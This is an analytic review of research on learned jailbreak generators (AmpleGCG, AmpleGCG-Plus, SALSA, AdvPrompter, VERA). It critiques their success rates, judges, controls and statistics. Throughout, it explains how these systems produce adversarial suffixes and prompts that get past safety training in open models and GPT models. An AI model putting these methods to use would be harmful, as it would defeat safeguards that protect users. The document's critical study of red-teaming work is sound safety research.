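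However, these requests were hard only for a search that optimises a suffix for one request at a time. Liao and Sun also ran GCG on 25 requests at once and kept the best suffix from each step, which gave 257 universal suffixes. Using the same list for every request, without tailoring suffixes to requests, succeeded on 80% of the 56 hard ones, compared with 27% for a single universal suffix.

Selecting hard requests also distorts the comparison with the original search on the full test set. Searching separately for each request and keeping every candidate succeeded on only 16 of the 100 test requests, but Liao and Sun had chosen 56 of the 100 because that method failed on them.

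The fixed list is a better comparison. With 257 suffixes per request, it broke 94% of the test requests and AmpleGCG broke 99%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The list had the higher success rate per attempt, with about 30 working suffixes for each broken request compared with AmpleGCG's 12. But one of the published figures for the list must be wrong or come from a different run. If the list broke 80% of the 56 hard requests, or 45, then breaking all 44 of the others would bring the total to only 89%, below the reported 94%.

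AmpleGCG had a larger advantage over the fixed list on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 requests that are phrased as questions and differ from AdvBench in topic. It succeeded on 90% of them with 100 suffixes per request and on 99% with 200, while the fixed list succeeded on 80% with 257. This shows that the generator works on requests unlike those in its corpus, but its advantage may come from using more varied suffixes. All the suffixes on the list came from one run of the search, and turning one into another took fewer edits on average than it did for AmpleGCG's suffixes.

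Suffixes in the corpus may not have been specific to their requests. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that most of 1,200 suffixes, each optimised for a single request to Gemma2-2B-it, also worked on at least 2% of a set of 741 harmful requests. A generator trained on such suffixes could do well on a new request without adapting its suffixes to it. A direct test would be to swap AmpleGCG's suffixes between requests and measure how far the success rate falls.

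### Transfer to other models

When Liao and Sun trained the generator on suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 suffixes per request succeeded on 57% of requests to Vicuna-7B and 87% to Mistral-7B-Instruct. A generator trained on suffixes for Vicuna-7B succeeded on 92% of requests to Mistral but none to Llama-2. They suggest that Vicuna, which its developers trained on ChatGPT's responses, has only superficial safety training. Suffixes just strong enough for Vicuna would then fail against a better-defended model. The failure against Llama-2 shows that a generator can learn to attack one model without learning anything useful against another, but on their explanation it doesn't rule out a shared structure.

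To attack OpenAI's closed models, Liao and Sun built a new corpus from suffixes that worked on four open models at once, two versions of Vicuna and two of Guanaco. They tested 50 requests, added two stricter judges and checked the successes by hand. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 complied with 92% of requests at 200 AmpleGCG suffixes and 98% at 400. With a fixed phrase added to each suffix, the figure was 99%, which is not a possible share of 50 requests and presumably reflects rounding or averaging. A fixed list of 140 universal suffixes from the same four models succeeded on 56% of requests. GPT-4 complied with only three requests (6%) at 200 AmpleGCG suffixes and six (12%) at 400.

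The contrast suggests that success on GPT-3.5 may have depended on its resemblance to Vicuna. If Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's responses, it may have acquired some of the same weaknesses, and GPT-4 may not have shared them.

### What AmpleGCG-Plus changed

Kumar and colleagues first tested which parts of the training mattered. They compared generators against Llama-2-7B-Chat at 100 suffixes per request, with Beaver-Cost as the judge.

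| Starting point | Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Sample of successful suffixes | 78% |
| Random weights | All successful suffixes | 74% |
| Pre-trained Llama-2-7B | Sample of successful suffixes | 93% |
| Pre-trained Llama-2-7B | All successful suffixes | 96% |
| Pre-trained Llama-2-7B | All suffixes passing a stricter filter | 99% |

The last three rows differ from one another by only a few requests. (The paper gives the size of this test set as 50, which can't produce odd percentages.) Pre-training made a larger difference, even though the suffixes are gibberish. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model already trained on language is better at grouping similar requests and matching suffixes to them.

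The generator that started from random weights had no exposure to English beyond 318 requests, so it can hardly have understood new ones, yet its suffixes succeeded on 78% of them. Most of that success probably came from suffixes that work on many requests. Pre-training added a further 15 points on the same data. That gain may come from using the content of the request, although a pre-trained model may also be better at learning strings.

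The final version, AmpleGCG-Plus, combines pre-training, all the available data and the stricter filter. Its corpus for Llama-2 has about 5 million pairs, nearly 90 times as many as AmpleGCG's. The next table compares the two generators on Llama-2-7B-Chat. An attack was counted as a success only if both Beaver-Cost and a second classifier, from HarmBench, classified the response as harmful.

| Requests | Suffixes per request | AmpleGCG | AmpleGCG-Plus |
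|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 100 | 81% | 90% |
| AdvBench | 200 | 90% | 95% |
| AdvBench | 400 | 93% | 97% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | 79% | 96% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 200 | 91% | 100% |

AmpleGCG-Plus needed about half as many attempts as AmpleGCG to reach the same success rate on AdvBench. At a budget of 200, it also found more unique successful suffixes per request, 10.3 compared with 7.0.

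The gains on closed models were mostly small. With 200 suffixes for each of 50 requests, success rose from 6% to 12% on GPT-4, from 20% to 24% on GPT-4o mini and from 16% to 18% on GPT-4o. The GPT-4o gain amounts to one request, despite a corpus more than 200 times larger than the original generator's. With the fixed phrase added, GPT-4 complied with 22% of requests, compared with 6% for AmpleGCG. The choice of source models seems to matter more than the amount of data. When Rajput and Subramanyam later reran AmpleGCG-Plus as a baseline, they measured 1% success on GPT-4o with Llama-2 as the only source and 22% after adding Vicuna and Guanaco.

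Kumar and colleagues also tested AmpleGCG-Plus on a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal activations associated with harmful responses. The attack failed on all 100 test requests, so they extended it to all 520 requests in AdvBench, including those used in training. It succeeded on 10, using 65 different suffixes. Of these suffixes, 43 were absent from the training data and the other 22, about a third, were copies. The sample is small and comes from an unusually resistant target, but it shows that the generator both reproduces successful suffixes from its training data and writes new ones that work.

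### False positives in the corpus and the results

Liao and Sun acknowledge that their judges accepted some responses that were not harmful, both when they built the corpus and when they measured success. Kumar and colleagues give examples. In one, Llama-2 explained the gibberish as if it were code and did not address the request. The response contains no refusal, and Beaver-Cost counted it as a success.

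Such errors were common. When Kumar and colleagues applied the HarmBench classifier to the 6.6 million pairs that had passed the original filter, it rejected about 1.6 million (24%). A generator trained without this second filter learns partly to distract the target model rather than make it comply, and the same lenient judge then rewards it for doing so.

Requiring both judges to agree reduced AmpleGCG's success rate at 100 suffixes from 93% to 81%. For the 12 requests that no longer counted as successes, the second judge had rejected every apparent success. The number of unique successful suffixes fell by 30% to 40%, depending on the budget, so at a budget of 200 the true share of working samples was probably closer to 3% or 4% than to 5% or 6%.

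The gain from the new generator also depends on the judge. At 100 suffixes on AdvBench, AmpleGCG-Plus beat AmpleGCG by 3 points according to Beaver-Cost alone and by 9 points when both judges had to agree. A stricter filter would probably have this effect, because it removes training examples that only the lenient judge accepts. But the HarmBench classifier both selected the training data and helped to score the results, so AmpleGCG-Plus may have learned to satisfy that classifier in particular. Zhu and colleagues found that this classifier was also too lenient, especially with newer models. On Gemma-2, people judged about 10% of attacks successful, while automatic judges gave rates as high as nearly 40%.

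## Experiments with a variational autoencoder trained on suffixes

Rajput and Subramanyam trained SALSA, a variational autoencoder, on suffixes alone, whereas AmpleGCG's generator also takes a request as input. They wanted to find out whether effective jailbreaks depend on individual requests or "reflect a more general adversarial structure". SALSA is the most literal attempt to learn an adversarial manifold, with an explicit latent space from which it draws new attacks.

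### Encoder, decoder and prior

Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced variational autoencoders. SALSA's encoder takes a suffix s and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the latent code. During training, the program samples a code z from the normal distributions with these means and standard deviations. The decoder is trained to reproduce s by predicting each token from z and the tokens before it. After training, new codes come from the prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate.

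Write q(z | s) for the encoder's distribution and p(z) for the prior. Training maximises the average, over all suffixes in the corpus, of

E[log p_θ(s | z)] − β KL(q(z | s), p(z)),

where E is the average over codes drawn from q(z | s). The log-probability measures how well the decoder reconstructs the suffix. The divergence penalises codes that stray from the prior, and β sets the weight of the penalty. For a single coordinate, the divergence is

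½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

The divergence is zero if μ is 0 and σ is 1 for that suffix, which matches the prior. If this is true for every suffix, the coordinate carries no information about which suffix was encoded. An encoder makes a code distinctive by moving μ away from 0 or shrinking σ below 1, and either change increases the divergence. Rajput and Subramanyam set β to 1, as in the original design.

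Without the penalty, the encoder could map each suffix to a separate tiny region. A random draw would then usually land between regions, where the decoder had no training. The penalty widens the regions and pushes them together. After training, the decoder alone generates up to 20 tokens from each draw.

This procedure does not use the request, so every request gets suffixes from the same distribution. An attacker could generate one list and keep reusing it, although Rajput and Subramanyam draw a new set for each request. The objective also does not measure whether a suffix works. The decoder learns to write strings that resemble the corpus, so its success depends on how good the corpus is and on whether the resemblance preserves what makes those suffixes effective.

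### A small corpus, mostly from one model

The 1,686 training suffixes come from a public collection that accompanies *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. Of these, 1,274 (76%) came from GCG searches against Gemma-2-2b-it, 299 from searches against Qwen2.5-1.5b, and 113 from searches against Llama-3.1-8b. Rajput and Subramanyam pooled the three sources, hoping to dilute suffixes that suit only one model's safety training, but the large share from Gemma limits the dilution. They acknowledge the imbalance and leave its effect to future work. They did not train a generator on the Gemma suffixes alone for comparison, so the benefit of pooling is untested.

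Many of the suffixes are only partly optimised. Rajput and Subramanyam deliberately kept intermediate stages of the GCG searches. They argued that finished suffixes show only where a search stopped, whereas earlier stages fill in the region around that point. Without the intermediate stages, they would also have had too few suffixes to train the model. The study that produced the collection describes 300 complete searches on Gemma and 50 on each of the other two models. If the corpus comes from those searches, at most 400 of the suffixes are end points and the rest are earlier stages. Neighbouring stages share most of their tokens, so the corpus may contain little more variety than 400 separate suffixes would.

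Rajput and Subramanyam describe the corpus as a set of successful suffixes, and their total variation argument assumes that each one exceeds some minimum success rate. The collection includes harmfulness scores that could be used to select such suffixes, but they describe removing only GCG's starting strings and duplicates, so weak suffixes probably remained. In a separate test of finished suffixes, each optimised for one request, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* reports an average success rate across requests of 35% for Qwen2.5, 11% for Gemma-2 and 2% for Llama-3.1. Each suffix was tested on the same model it was optimised against.

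The corpus is also small for this type of model. SALSA's architecture follows *A Stable Variational Autoencoder for Text Modelling* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019), which trained on about 42,000 sentences with a vocabulary of at most 10,000 words. SALSA's 1,686 suffixes, at 20 tokens each, contain about 34,000 tokens, roughly one for every entry in its 32,000-token vocabulary. The model starts from the token embeddings of Llama-2-7b-chat, which give it some prior information about rare tokens. It then trained on the corpus for a thousand epochs, enough to make memorisation a serious possibility.

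### Does the latent space have a low dimension?

The latent code contains 512 numbers because of the size of the decoder, a two-layer LSTM (a recurrent network that processes text one token at a time). Each layer starts from two internal vectors of 128 numbers, and the code fills all four. The code's length is therefore a design choice and does not estimate how many ways successful attacks can vary.

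Rajput and Subramanyam refer to "the adversarial manifold" but do not measure its intrinsic dimension. They could have trained models with progressively shorter codes to find the length at which attack success begins to fall. They could also have counted the coordinates in which the encoder differs from the prior, because a coordinate that always matches the prior is unused. Without either measurement, SALSA gives no evidence that successful suffixes occupy a low-dimensional set.

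The decoder may not use the latent code z. *Improved Variational Autoencoders for Text Modeling using Dilated Convolutions* (2017) describes a common failure in which the KL divergence shrinks almost to zero during training. The encoder then outputs the prior for every text, the decoder ignores z, and the model becomes an ordinary language model. Such a model could still generate varied and effective suffixes if it sampled its tokens, but z would not affect them.

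Li and colleagues designed their architecture to prevent this collapse. Earlier text models applied the KL penalty only to the encoder's state after the last token, whereas theirs applies it after every token and takes the average. On a set of newspaper sentences, their model reached a KL divergence of 10.4, compared with 2 for a standard model. But 10.4 natural-log units is only about 15 bits, and a 20-token suffix contains roughly 300. The figure is probably an average over tokens, so the final code, the only one the decoder receives, could carry more. If SALSA behaves similarly, though, the decoder adds most of the detail in a suffix as it generates each token.

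Averaging also means that in a suffix of 20 tokens, the divergence of the final code counts for only about a twentieth of the penalty. The codes of the training suffixes may therefore lie further from the prior than one would expect with β = 1, and a draw from the prior could land in a region where the decoder had little training.

Rajput and Subramanyam do not report SALSA's KL values, so how much the latent code matters is unknown. One test would be to fix z at a single value, sample tokens from the decoder and see whether attack success falls. Another would be to train a plain language model of the same size on the same suffixes. If it did equally well, the corpus would be enough to explain the results without the latent space.

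### Results with a hundred attempts

Rajput and Subramanyam tested SALSA on 100 AdvBench requests, none of which had been used to generate its training suffixes. The judge was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open model from OpenAI that checks text against a written policy. The table compares SALSA with AmpleGCG-Plus and with a GCG search, which yields one suffix per request.

| Target model | GCG, one suffix | AmpleGCG-Plus, K = 100 | SALSA, K = 100 |
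|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 22% | 99% | 96% |
| Vicuna-7b | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7b | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | – | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | – | 22% | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | – | – | 100% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | – | – | 100% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | – | – | 100% |

For GPT-4o, the table gives AmpleGCG-Plus's result with Vicuna and Guanaco among its source models, not the 1% it reached with Llama-2 alone.

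The comparison with GCG mostly reflects the number of attempts. On Llama-2-13b-chat, one GCG suffix succeeded on 22% of requests and one SALSA suffix on 5%. If each SALSA suffix has an independent 5% chance of success, about five of them match one GCG suffix. GCG had the advantage of searching against this model directly. However, the choice of requests may have lowered its score, because Rajput and Subramanyam followed the AmpleGCG protocol, whose test set deliberately includes many requests on which GCG had failed.

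AmpleGCG-Plus is a fairer comparison at the same budget, and the results suggest that a generator can work without reading the request. SALSA's success rate came within three percentage points of AmpleGCG-Plus's on Llama-2-13b-chat, although AmpleGCG-Plus had learned from suffixes for that model and SALSA had not. In five further runs with different random draws, SALSA averaged 98.6%. But both systems are so close to 100% that a benefit from reading the request might not show. A test at K = 10 would be more likely to detect one.

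High success rates on weakly protected models are weak evidence of what a generator has learned. SALSA reached 100% on Vicuna-7B, but LIAR did almost as well with ordinary text. The results on Llama-2 are more informative. LIAR reached only 3.9% with 100 attempts on the 7-billion-parameter version, while SALSA reached 96% on the 13-billion-parameter version. The judges and model sizes differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that SALSA's suffixes have an effect that ordinary text does not. Since the corpus came from other model families, GCG suffixes must also retain some of their effect across families.

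Rajput and Subramanyam regard the results on the three newer open models as their strongest evidence of shared structure. Mistral-Small and Olmo are much larger than the source models and come from different families, though Llama-3.2-3B is closely related to one source model. Rajput and Subramanyam concede that rates of 100% do not allow finer comparisons. They also tested only SALSA on these models, which is a more basic problem because unchanged requests, random strings or suffixes taken directly from the corpus might also have reached 100%.

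Rajput and Subramanyam also tested SALSA on MaliciousInstruct, whose requests cover different topics, with Llama-2-13b-chat as the target. It succeeded on 85% of requests when scored by gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 97% when scored by the HarmBench classifier. The generator doesn't take the request as input and so cannot adapt to the new topics, which makes this mainly a test of whether suffixes found for one set of requests work on another. They write that both generative approaches did well on this dataset, but they publish a result only for SALSA.

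### Generation time

SALSA takes 0.041 seconds to write 100 suffixes for a request, compared with 3.46 seconds for AmpleGCG-Plus. A GCG search for a single suffix takes 367 seconds. SALSA is faster than AmpleGCG-Plus because its decoder, a two-layer LSTM, requires far less computation per token than the language model that AmpleGCG-Plus uses.

These times leave out most of the work, including training and the searches that produced the corpus. At 367 seconds each, 400 searches would take about 41 hours, though the actual time was probably shorter because the source models were smaller than the one in the timing test. The times also leave out the target model's 100 responses to each request and the judge's assessment of them.

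For a closed model, these responses are likely to be the main expense. Rajput and Subramanyam repeated their evaluation with different random draws only on Llama-2-13b-chat because, they explain, each repeat on a closed model would require another 10,000 paid responses. Cutting the generation time from 3.46 seconds to 0.041 seconds saves less than six minutes over 100 requests and does not change the cost of the responses.

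### Success at smaller budgets

Rajput and Subramanyam measured success on Llama-2-13b-chat at seven budgets. The table compares their results with two calculations. The first gives every attempt on every request an independent 5% chance of success. The second draws each request's chance of success from a Beta distribution with α = 3 and β = 57, so requests differ in difficulty but the average is still 5%.

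| Attempts | Measured | Equal difficulty | Varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% | 50% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% | 66% |
| 35 | 80% | 83% | 76% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% | 85% |
| 75 | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99.4% | 95% |

Both calculations reproduce the general shape of the measurements. If all requests are equally difficult, predicted success is too high from 50 attempts onwards, and a moderate spread of difficulty corrects this. But the evidence for a spread is weak, because the 5% rate is only a rough estimate. A rate of 4% for every request would match the measurements to within four points at every budget except 25. The figure at the bottom of the table was also probably low by chance, because the five later runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, too small for any of them to have been as low as 96%.

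SALSA's success on this model is therefore about what many independent attempts would achieve if each had a 4% or 5% chance. Rajput and Subramanyam also argue from the steep rise that success must be spread over "a broad region of the latent space", because a generator that had settled on a few highly reliable suffixes would already do well with one attempt.

They are right to rule out a few reliable suffixes as the explanation, but the measurements contain no information about the latent space. Random draws from a list would produce the same curve if about 5% of the strings worked on any given request. So would repeating a single suffix, if the target model varied its answers and complied 5% of the time. Only the 5% rate could be evidence of learned structure, and only when compared with the rate for strings that the generator did not write.

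### Drawing suffixes straight from the corpus

In their most useful experiment, Rajput and Subramanyam replaced SALSA's generated suffixes with 100 suffixes drawn at random from the corpus for each request to GPT-4o. They kept the budget, requests and judge the same. The corpus suffixes succeeded on 32% of requests (95% confidence interval 24% to 42%), compared with 45% for SALSA (36% to 55%).

Old suffixes used without a generator thus achieved about 70% of SALSA's success rate. They also did better than AmpleGCG-Plus, which reached 22% with its larger set of source models, although a difference of ten requests in 100 could be due to chance. Most of SALSA's success on GPT-4o may therefore come from the choice of corpus.

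The remaining 13 points would be the generator's own contribution. A standard test that treats the two results as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.06, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the methods were equally good. Because both methods faced the same 100 requests, a paired test would be more appropriate. It counts only the requests on which one method succeeded and the other failed. If SALSA succeeded wherever the corpus did and on 13 more requests, the p-value would be about 0.0002. If the two methods' successes were largely unrelated, it would stay near 0.06. Rajput and Subramanyam do not publish the results for individual requests that the paired test requires.

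Rajput and Subramanyam argue that a generator that had only memorised its corpus "could at best match direct sampling", but it could do better by reproducing strong suffixes more often than weak ones, because direct sampling draws each suffix with equal probability. SALSA's objective isn't designed to favour strong suffixes, but it could do so indirectly if they contain patterns that are common in the corpus. Counting exact copies among the generated suffixes would test for memorisation. Kumar and colleagues did this for AmpleGCG-Plus, but Rajput and Subramanyam do not report such a count.

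Greater variety is another possible explanation. A hundred suffixes drawn from the corpus will include some near-duplicates. A generator that recombined pieces of different suffixes would produce fewer repeats, so it could succeed more often even if its individual suffixes were no stronger.

The gap per attempt is also tiny. If all requests were equally difficult, 45% at K = 100 would correspond to a single-sample success rate of 0.6%, and 32% to a rate of 0.4%. Rates this low are sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly counted one harmless response in 200 as a success, a method with no real successes would score 39% at K = 100.

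The poor result for AmpleGCG-Plus with Llama-2 suffixes is some reassurance on this point. The generator failed on 99 of the 100 requests, so the same judge rejected all 9,900 responses to them. But most of those responses may have been plain refusals, which are easier to classify than the confused answers that a partly effective suffix can produce.

Rajput and Subramanyam chose GPT-4o for this control because the methods' success rates were too close together on the other targets in their main comparison. Llama-2-13b-chat would also have worked with fewer attempts per request. With 15 attempts, SALSA succeeded on 48% of requests, so another method could have done better or worse. Because the model is open, they could also have run as many requests as a precise comparison required.

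### Missing controls and unreported decoding

The experiments also lack two controls at equal budgets. One is random suffixes, to measure how much any strange text weakens refusals. The other is the unchanged request, which can succeed through repetition if the target's answers vary.

Kumar and colleagues ruled out such variation in their open targets by having them always pick the most probable token, and the study that produced SALSA's corpus did the same. Rajput and Subramanyam do not report their targets' settings. They also do not say whether SALSA's decoder picks the most probable token or chooses at random.

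These omissions limit what can be concluded about the generator from the budget table. If the target and SALSA's decoder always picked the most probable token, only the latent code could make one attempt differ from the next, and the rise from 5% to 96% would be good evidence that the decoder uses the code. But if the decoder sampled tokens, it could produce the same rise without using the code, and a target that varied its answers would add further chances of success.

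For GPT-4o, the 1% success rate of AmpleGCG-Plus with Llama-2 suffixes partly makes up for the missing control. If repetition or any kind of gibberish often jailbroke GPT-4o, this attack should have succeeded more often. The suffixes in SALSA's corpus therefore seem to have some property that helps jailbreak GPT-4o. No comparable result exists for the three newer open models, where controls would be much cheaper to run.

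### Human ratings

Because SALSA and AmpleGCG-Plus both reached 100% on Mistral-7b, Rajput and Subramanyam asked people to compare the quality of the responses. They picked 20 AdvBench requests at random. For each request, they chose two responses that the automatic judge had accepted, one per system. Four researchers in AI and language processing rated all 40 responses from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning a stronger attack.

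| Quality rated | AmpleGCG-Plus | SALSA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the request | 3.62 | 4.62 | 1.00 |
| Harmfulness | 3.79 | 4.26 | 0.47 |
| Fluency | 3.65 | 4.26 | 0.61 |

Rajput and Subramanyam write that the gap is widest for harmfulness, but their figures show that it is narrowest there and widest for relevance. SALSA's advantage was mainly that its responses were more on topic and better written. The raters agreed well with one another, though least on the harmfulness of AmpleGCG-Plus's responses. However well they agreed, the 80 ratings per system on each scale cover only 20 responses, and Rajput and Subramanyam don't report how much the scores varied from one response to another.

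How Rajput and Subramanyam selected responses could also have influenced the result. An attack can succeed several times on the same request, and they do not explain how they chose among the resulting responses. They also do not say whether the raters knew which system had produced each response. Mistral-7b was one of the easiest targets and may have answered some of these requests without any suffix. Ratings of those answers would show whether SALSA's suffixes improve the response or only degrade it less than AmpleGCG-Plus's do.

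The examples that Rajput and Subramanyam publish suggest that some of the responses counted as successes for SALSA don't do what was requested. In one example, the model is asked for a program that gets around security measures, and they describe its response as executable code that addresses the request. The lines they print name a data file and then fill a list of "security measures" with words copied from the suffix, none of which would get around any security measure.

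## Experiments with generators trained on a target model's answers

Some generators learn from the target model's responses to their attacks instead of from a fixed attack corpus. Because this training includes attempts on the target, it is harder to compare learning with simple repetition. A method that tries hundreds of prompts before it reports one has already used a large sampling budget.

### AdvPrompter: learning from output probabilities

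Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained Llama-2-7B, which was also AmpleGCG's starting point, to read a request and write a suffix in ordinary English. For a request x and a target opening y, a good suffix s has a low value of

−Σ (1/t) log p(y_t | x + s, y_1 … y_(t−1)) − λ log p₀(s | x).

The first part is GCG's loss with extra weight on the early tokens of the opening. The second part penalises suffixes to which an ordinary language model, p₀, assigns low probability, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

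Training a generator directly on this objective is unstable, because a change to one token alters the context for every later token. Paulus and colleagues therefore alternate between two steps. They first run a search that builds suffixes token by token from candidates the generator proposes, favouring those that lower the loss. They then fine-tune the generator to make the finished suffixes more probable. This improves the candidates it proposes in the next round, which leads to better suffixes.

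The search needs the target's output probabilities but not its gradients, a level of access that Paulus and colleagues call "graybox". Once trained, the generator writes suffixes without querying the target.

The table shows results on 104 held-out AdvBench requests. The comparison methods search for universal suffixes. AutoDAN here is a gradient-guided search for readable text, unrelated to the genetic algorithm of the same name that VERA and GASP use as a baseline.

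| Target model | AdvPrompter, K = 1 | AdvPrompter, K = 10 | GCG, K = 1 | GCG, K = 10 | AutoDAN, K = 1 | AutoDAN, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 33.4% | 87.5% | 36.7% | 82.7% | 63.2% | 84.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 19.5% | 67.5% | 29.4% | 81.2% | 23.1% | 78.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 7.7% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3% | 96.1% | 46.2% | 99.0% | 51.9% | 86.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 78.8% | 98.1% | 58.5% | 90.2% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
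| Pythia-12B | 80.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | 96.4% | 100% |

On Vicuna-7B, one fixed AutoDAN suffix succeeded almost twice as often as one AdvPrompter suffix, although Paulus and colleagues emphasise that AdvPrompter adapts its suffixes to the request. AdvPrompter overtook AutoDAN only at ten attempts, and even then it beat both other methods on just three of the six targets. Its main advantage is that making ten varied attempts takes hardly more computation than making one.

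Trying varied suffixes also helped when the generator had no extra training. Paulus and colleagues sampled suffixes from the original Llama-2-7B and found that success against Vicuna-7B rose with the number of attempts, although the trained generator did better. LIAR later used the same effect with GPT-2.

Llama-2-7B-Chat was AdvPrompter's hardest target, and the best result there came after a "warm start", in which Paulus and colleagues first fine-tuned the generator on suffixes that their search had found against Vicuna-13B. This raised success at K = 10 from 7.7% to 46.1%. A plausible reason is that an untrained generator proposes almost nothing that weakens Llama-2's refusals, so the search has little to build on. The suffixes for Vicuna may share something useful with those for Llama-2, or they may simply teach the generator what an attack looks like.

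The judge only looked for refusal phrases, which is a particular problem with readable suffixes because they can change the question. In one published example, a suffix turned a request for help with bullying into a request to recognise it, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success. Paulus and colleagues rescored some results with StrongREJECT, which had GPT-4 grade each response from 0 to 1. At ten attempts (K = 10), AdvPrompter's score fell from 87.5% to 72.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 96.1% to 85.5% on Mistral-7B. The ranking of methods stayed the same at ten attempts, but at one attempt on Mistral-7B, GCG moved from last place to first, although Paulus and colleagues report that the ranking did not change.

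### What the 800-fold speed-up measures

Paulus and colleagues report that AdvPrompter is about 800 times faster than earlier methods. That is roughly right for writing a suffix, which takes a trained generator one or two seconds and a separate search for each request 21 to 23 minutes. But the generator must first be trained, which takes about 16 hours for a target with 7 billion parameters, enough time for separate searches to produce more than 40 suffixes. A universal suffix takes about six hours to find and can then be reused without further computation, so it still takes less time for an attacker who wants only one attempt per request.

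At one point the paper attributes the 800-fold gain to the search inside the training loop, but that figure seems too high for this search. It evaluates 48 candidates per token, about 43 times fewer than AutoDAN's roughly 2,048. The training time gives a similar estimate. Ten passes over 312 requests in 16 hours allow about 19 seconds per search, including fine-tuning, which is roughly 1/70 of the time AutoDAN needs.

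### VERA: approximating a distribution of successful prompts

*VERA* (Lochab, Yan and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for the target's output probabilities. Its generator, usually Vicuna-7B, rewrites a request as a new prompt and learns only from a judge's score of the target's response, so black-box access is enough. The generator must be trained separately for each request, so it avoids a new search only when an attacker wants many prompts for the same request.

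For a given request, let a be a rewritten prompt and let H be the event that the target gives a harmful response. The prior P(a) is the probability that the generator writes a before training. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution of prompts given that the response was harmful:

P(a | H) = P(H | a) P(a) / P(H).

VERA trains a distribution q(a) to approximate this posterior by reducing the divergence

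KL(q, P(· | H)) = E[log q(a) − log P(a | H)],

where E is the average over prompts drawn from q. Substituting Bayes' rule gives

KL(q, P(· | H)) = log P(H) − E[log P(H | a) + log P(a) − log q(a)].

The last average is called the evidence lower bound. A divergence can't be negative, so this average is never greater than log P(H), the logarithm of the "evidence". Since P(H) doesn't depend on q, raising the bound brings q closer to the posterior. A variational autoencoder such as SALSA maximises a bound of the same kind.

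The term log P(H | a) rewards prompts that succeed, and log P(a) rewards prompts to which the original model assigns high probability. The last term, −log q(a), rewards diversity because it is small for any prompt that q already produces often. At the optimum, each prompt appears in proportion to P(H | a) P(a). Suppose prompt A has a prior probability of 1% and works 10% of the time, while prompt B has a prior probability of 0.1% and works 90% of the time. The products are 0.1% and 0.09%, so the optimal generator produces A slightly more often than B, even though B works nine times as often.

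LIAR targets the same distribution as VERA if λ = 1 and its reward is the log-probability of a harmful response. VERA trains its generator to produce good samples more often, while LIAR leaves its generator unchanged.

P(H | a) is unknown, so Lochab and colleagues replace it with the judge's score for a single response. This introduces a bias against prompts whose scores vary from one response to another. If the responses to a prompt score 0.99 half the time and 0.01 the other half, their average score is 0.5, but the average logarithm of their scores is the same as for a constant score of about 0.1. The effect may be small in practice, because the scores of ten responses to the same prompt had an average standard deviation of 0.107.

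Training uses REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. It draws a batch of prompts, scores each with the expression inside the bound and adjusts the generator to favour prompts with higher scores. If the target refuses every prompt in the batch, the scores are nearly equal and the generator learns little.

### VERA's results and its best control

Lochab and colleagues tested VERA on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The table compares VERA with unaltered requests and with the best other method for each target. TAP is a black-box search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, TAP-T applies prompts that TAP found on another model, and R2D2 is a model trained to resist GCG.

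| Target model | Unaltered request | Best other method | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.8% | 32.5% (GCG) | 10.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.8% | 30.0% (GCG) | 21.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 24.3% | 66.0% (AutoDAN) | 70.0% |
| Baichuan-2-7B | 18.8% | 61.5% (GCG) | 64.8% |
| Orca-2-7B | 39.0% | 71.0% (AutoDAN) | 72.0% |
| R2D2 | 14.2% | 60.8% (TAP) | 63.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.0% | 47.5% (TAP-T) | 53.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 18.0% | 38.8% (TAP) | 48.5% |

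VERA came first on six of the eight targets, but its lead on the four open models among them was only 1 to 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Its success rates also include attempts made during training. VERA stops at the first prompt that the judge accepts, so for an easy request it may stop before the generator has learned anything. If no prompt is accepted, it stops after ten rounds of training, which would be 320 prompts per request if each round is one batch of 32.

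In the most informative comparison, Lochab and colleagues left the generator untrained, kept its instructions and selected the best of the same number of prompts as with the trained generator. Success fell from 94.0% to 48.5%. Repeated attempts and good instructions were therefore enough for about half of the requests, and training accounted for the other 45.5 percentage points.

Some details of this experiment are unclear. The 94.0% is higher than VERA's success rate on any target in the main test, so the requests were probably easier or the judge more lenient. A related experiment reports a rate of 76.53%, which doesn't match a whole number of successes out of 50, 100, 200 or 400 requests, so the runs may not all have covered the same set. The 45-point gap is still too large to dismiss, and it shows that a generator can learn to attack a given target on a given request. Because VERA starts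 training again for each request, the experiment can't show that successful attacks on different requests have anything in common.

The transfer results look like better evidence of common structure. Prompts that VERA found against Llama-2-7B succeeded on 62.8% of requests to Vicuna-7B and 53.5% of those to GPT-3.5. But prompts found against GPT-3.5 succeeded on only 2.3% of requests to Llama-2-7B, and prompts found against Gemini Pro succeeded on none of them.

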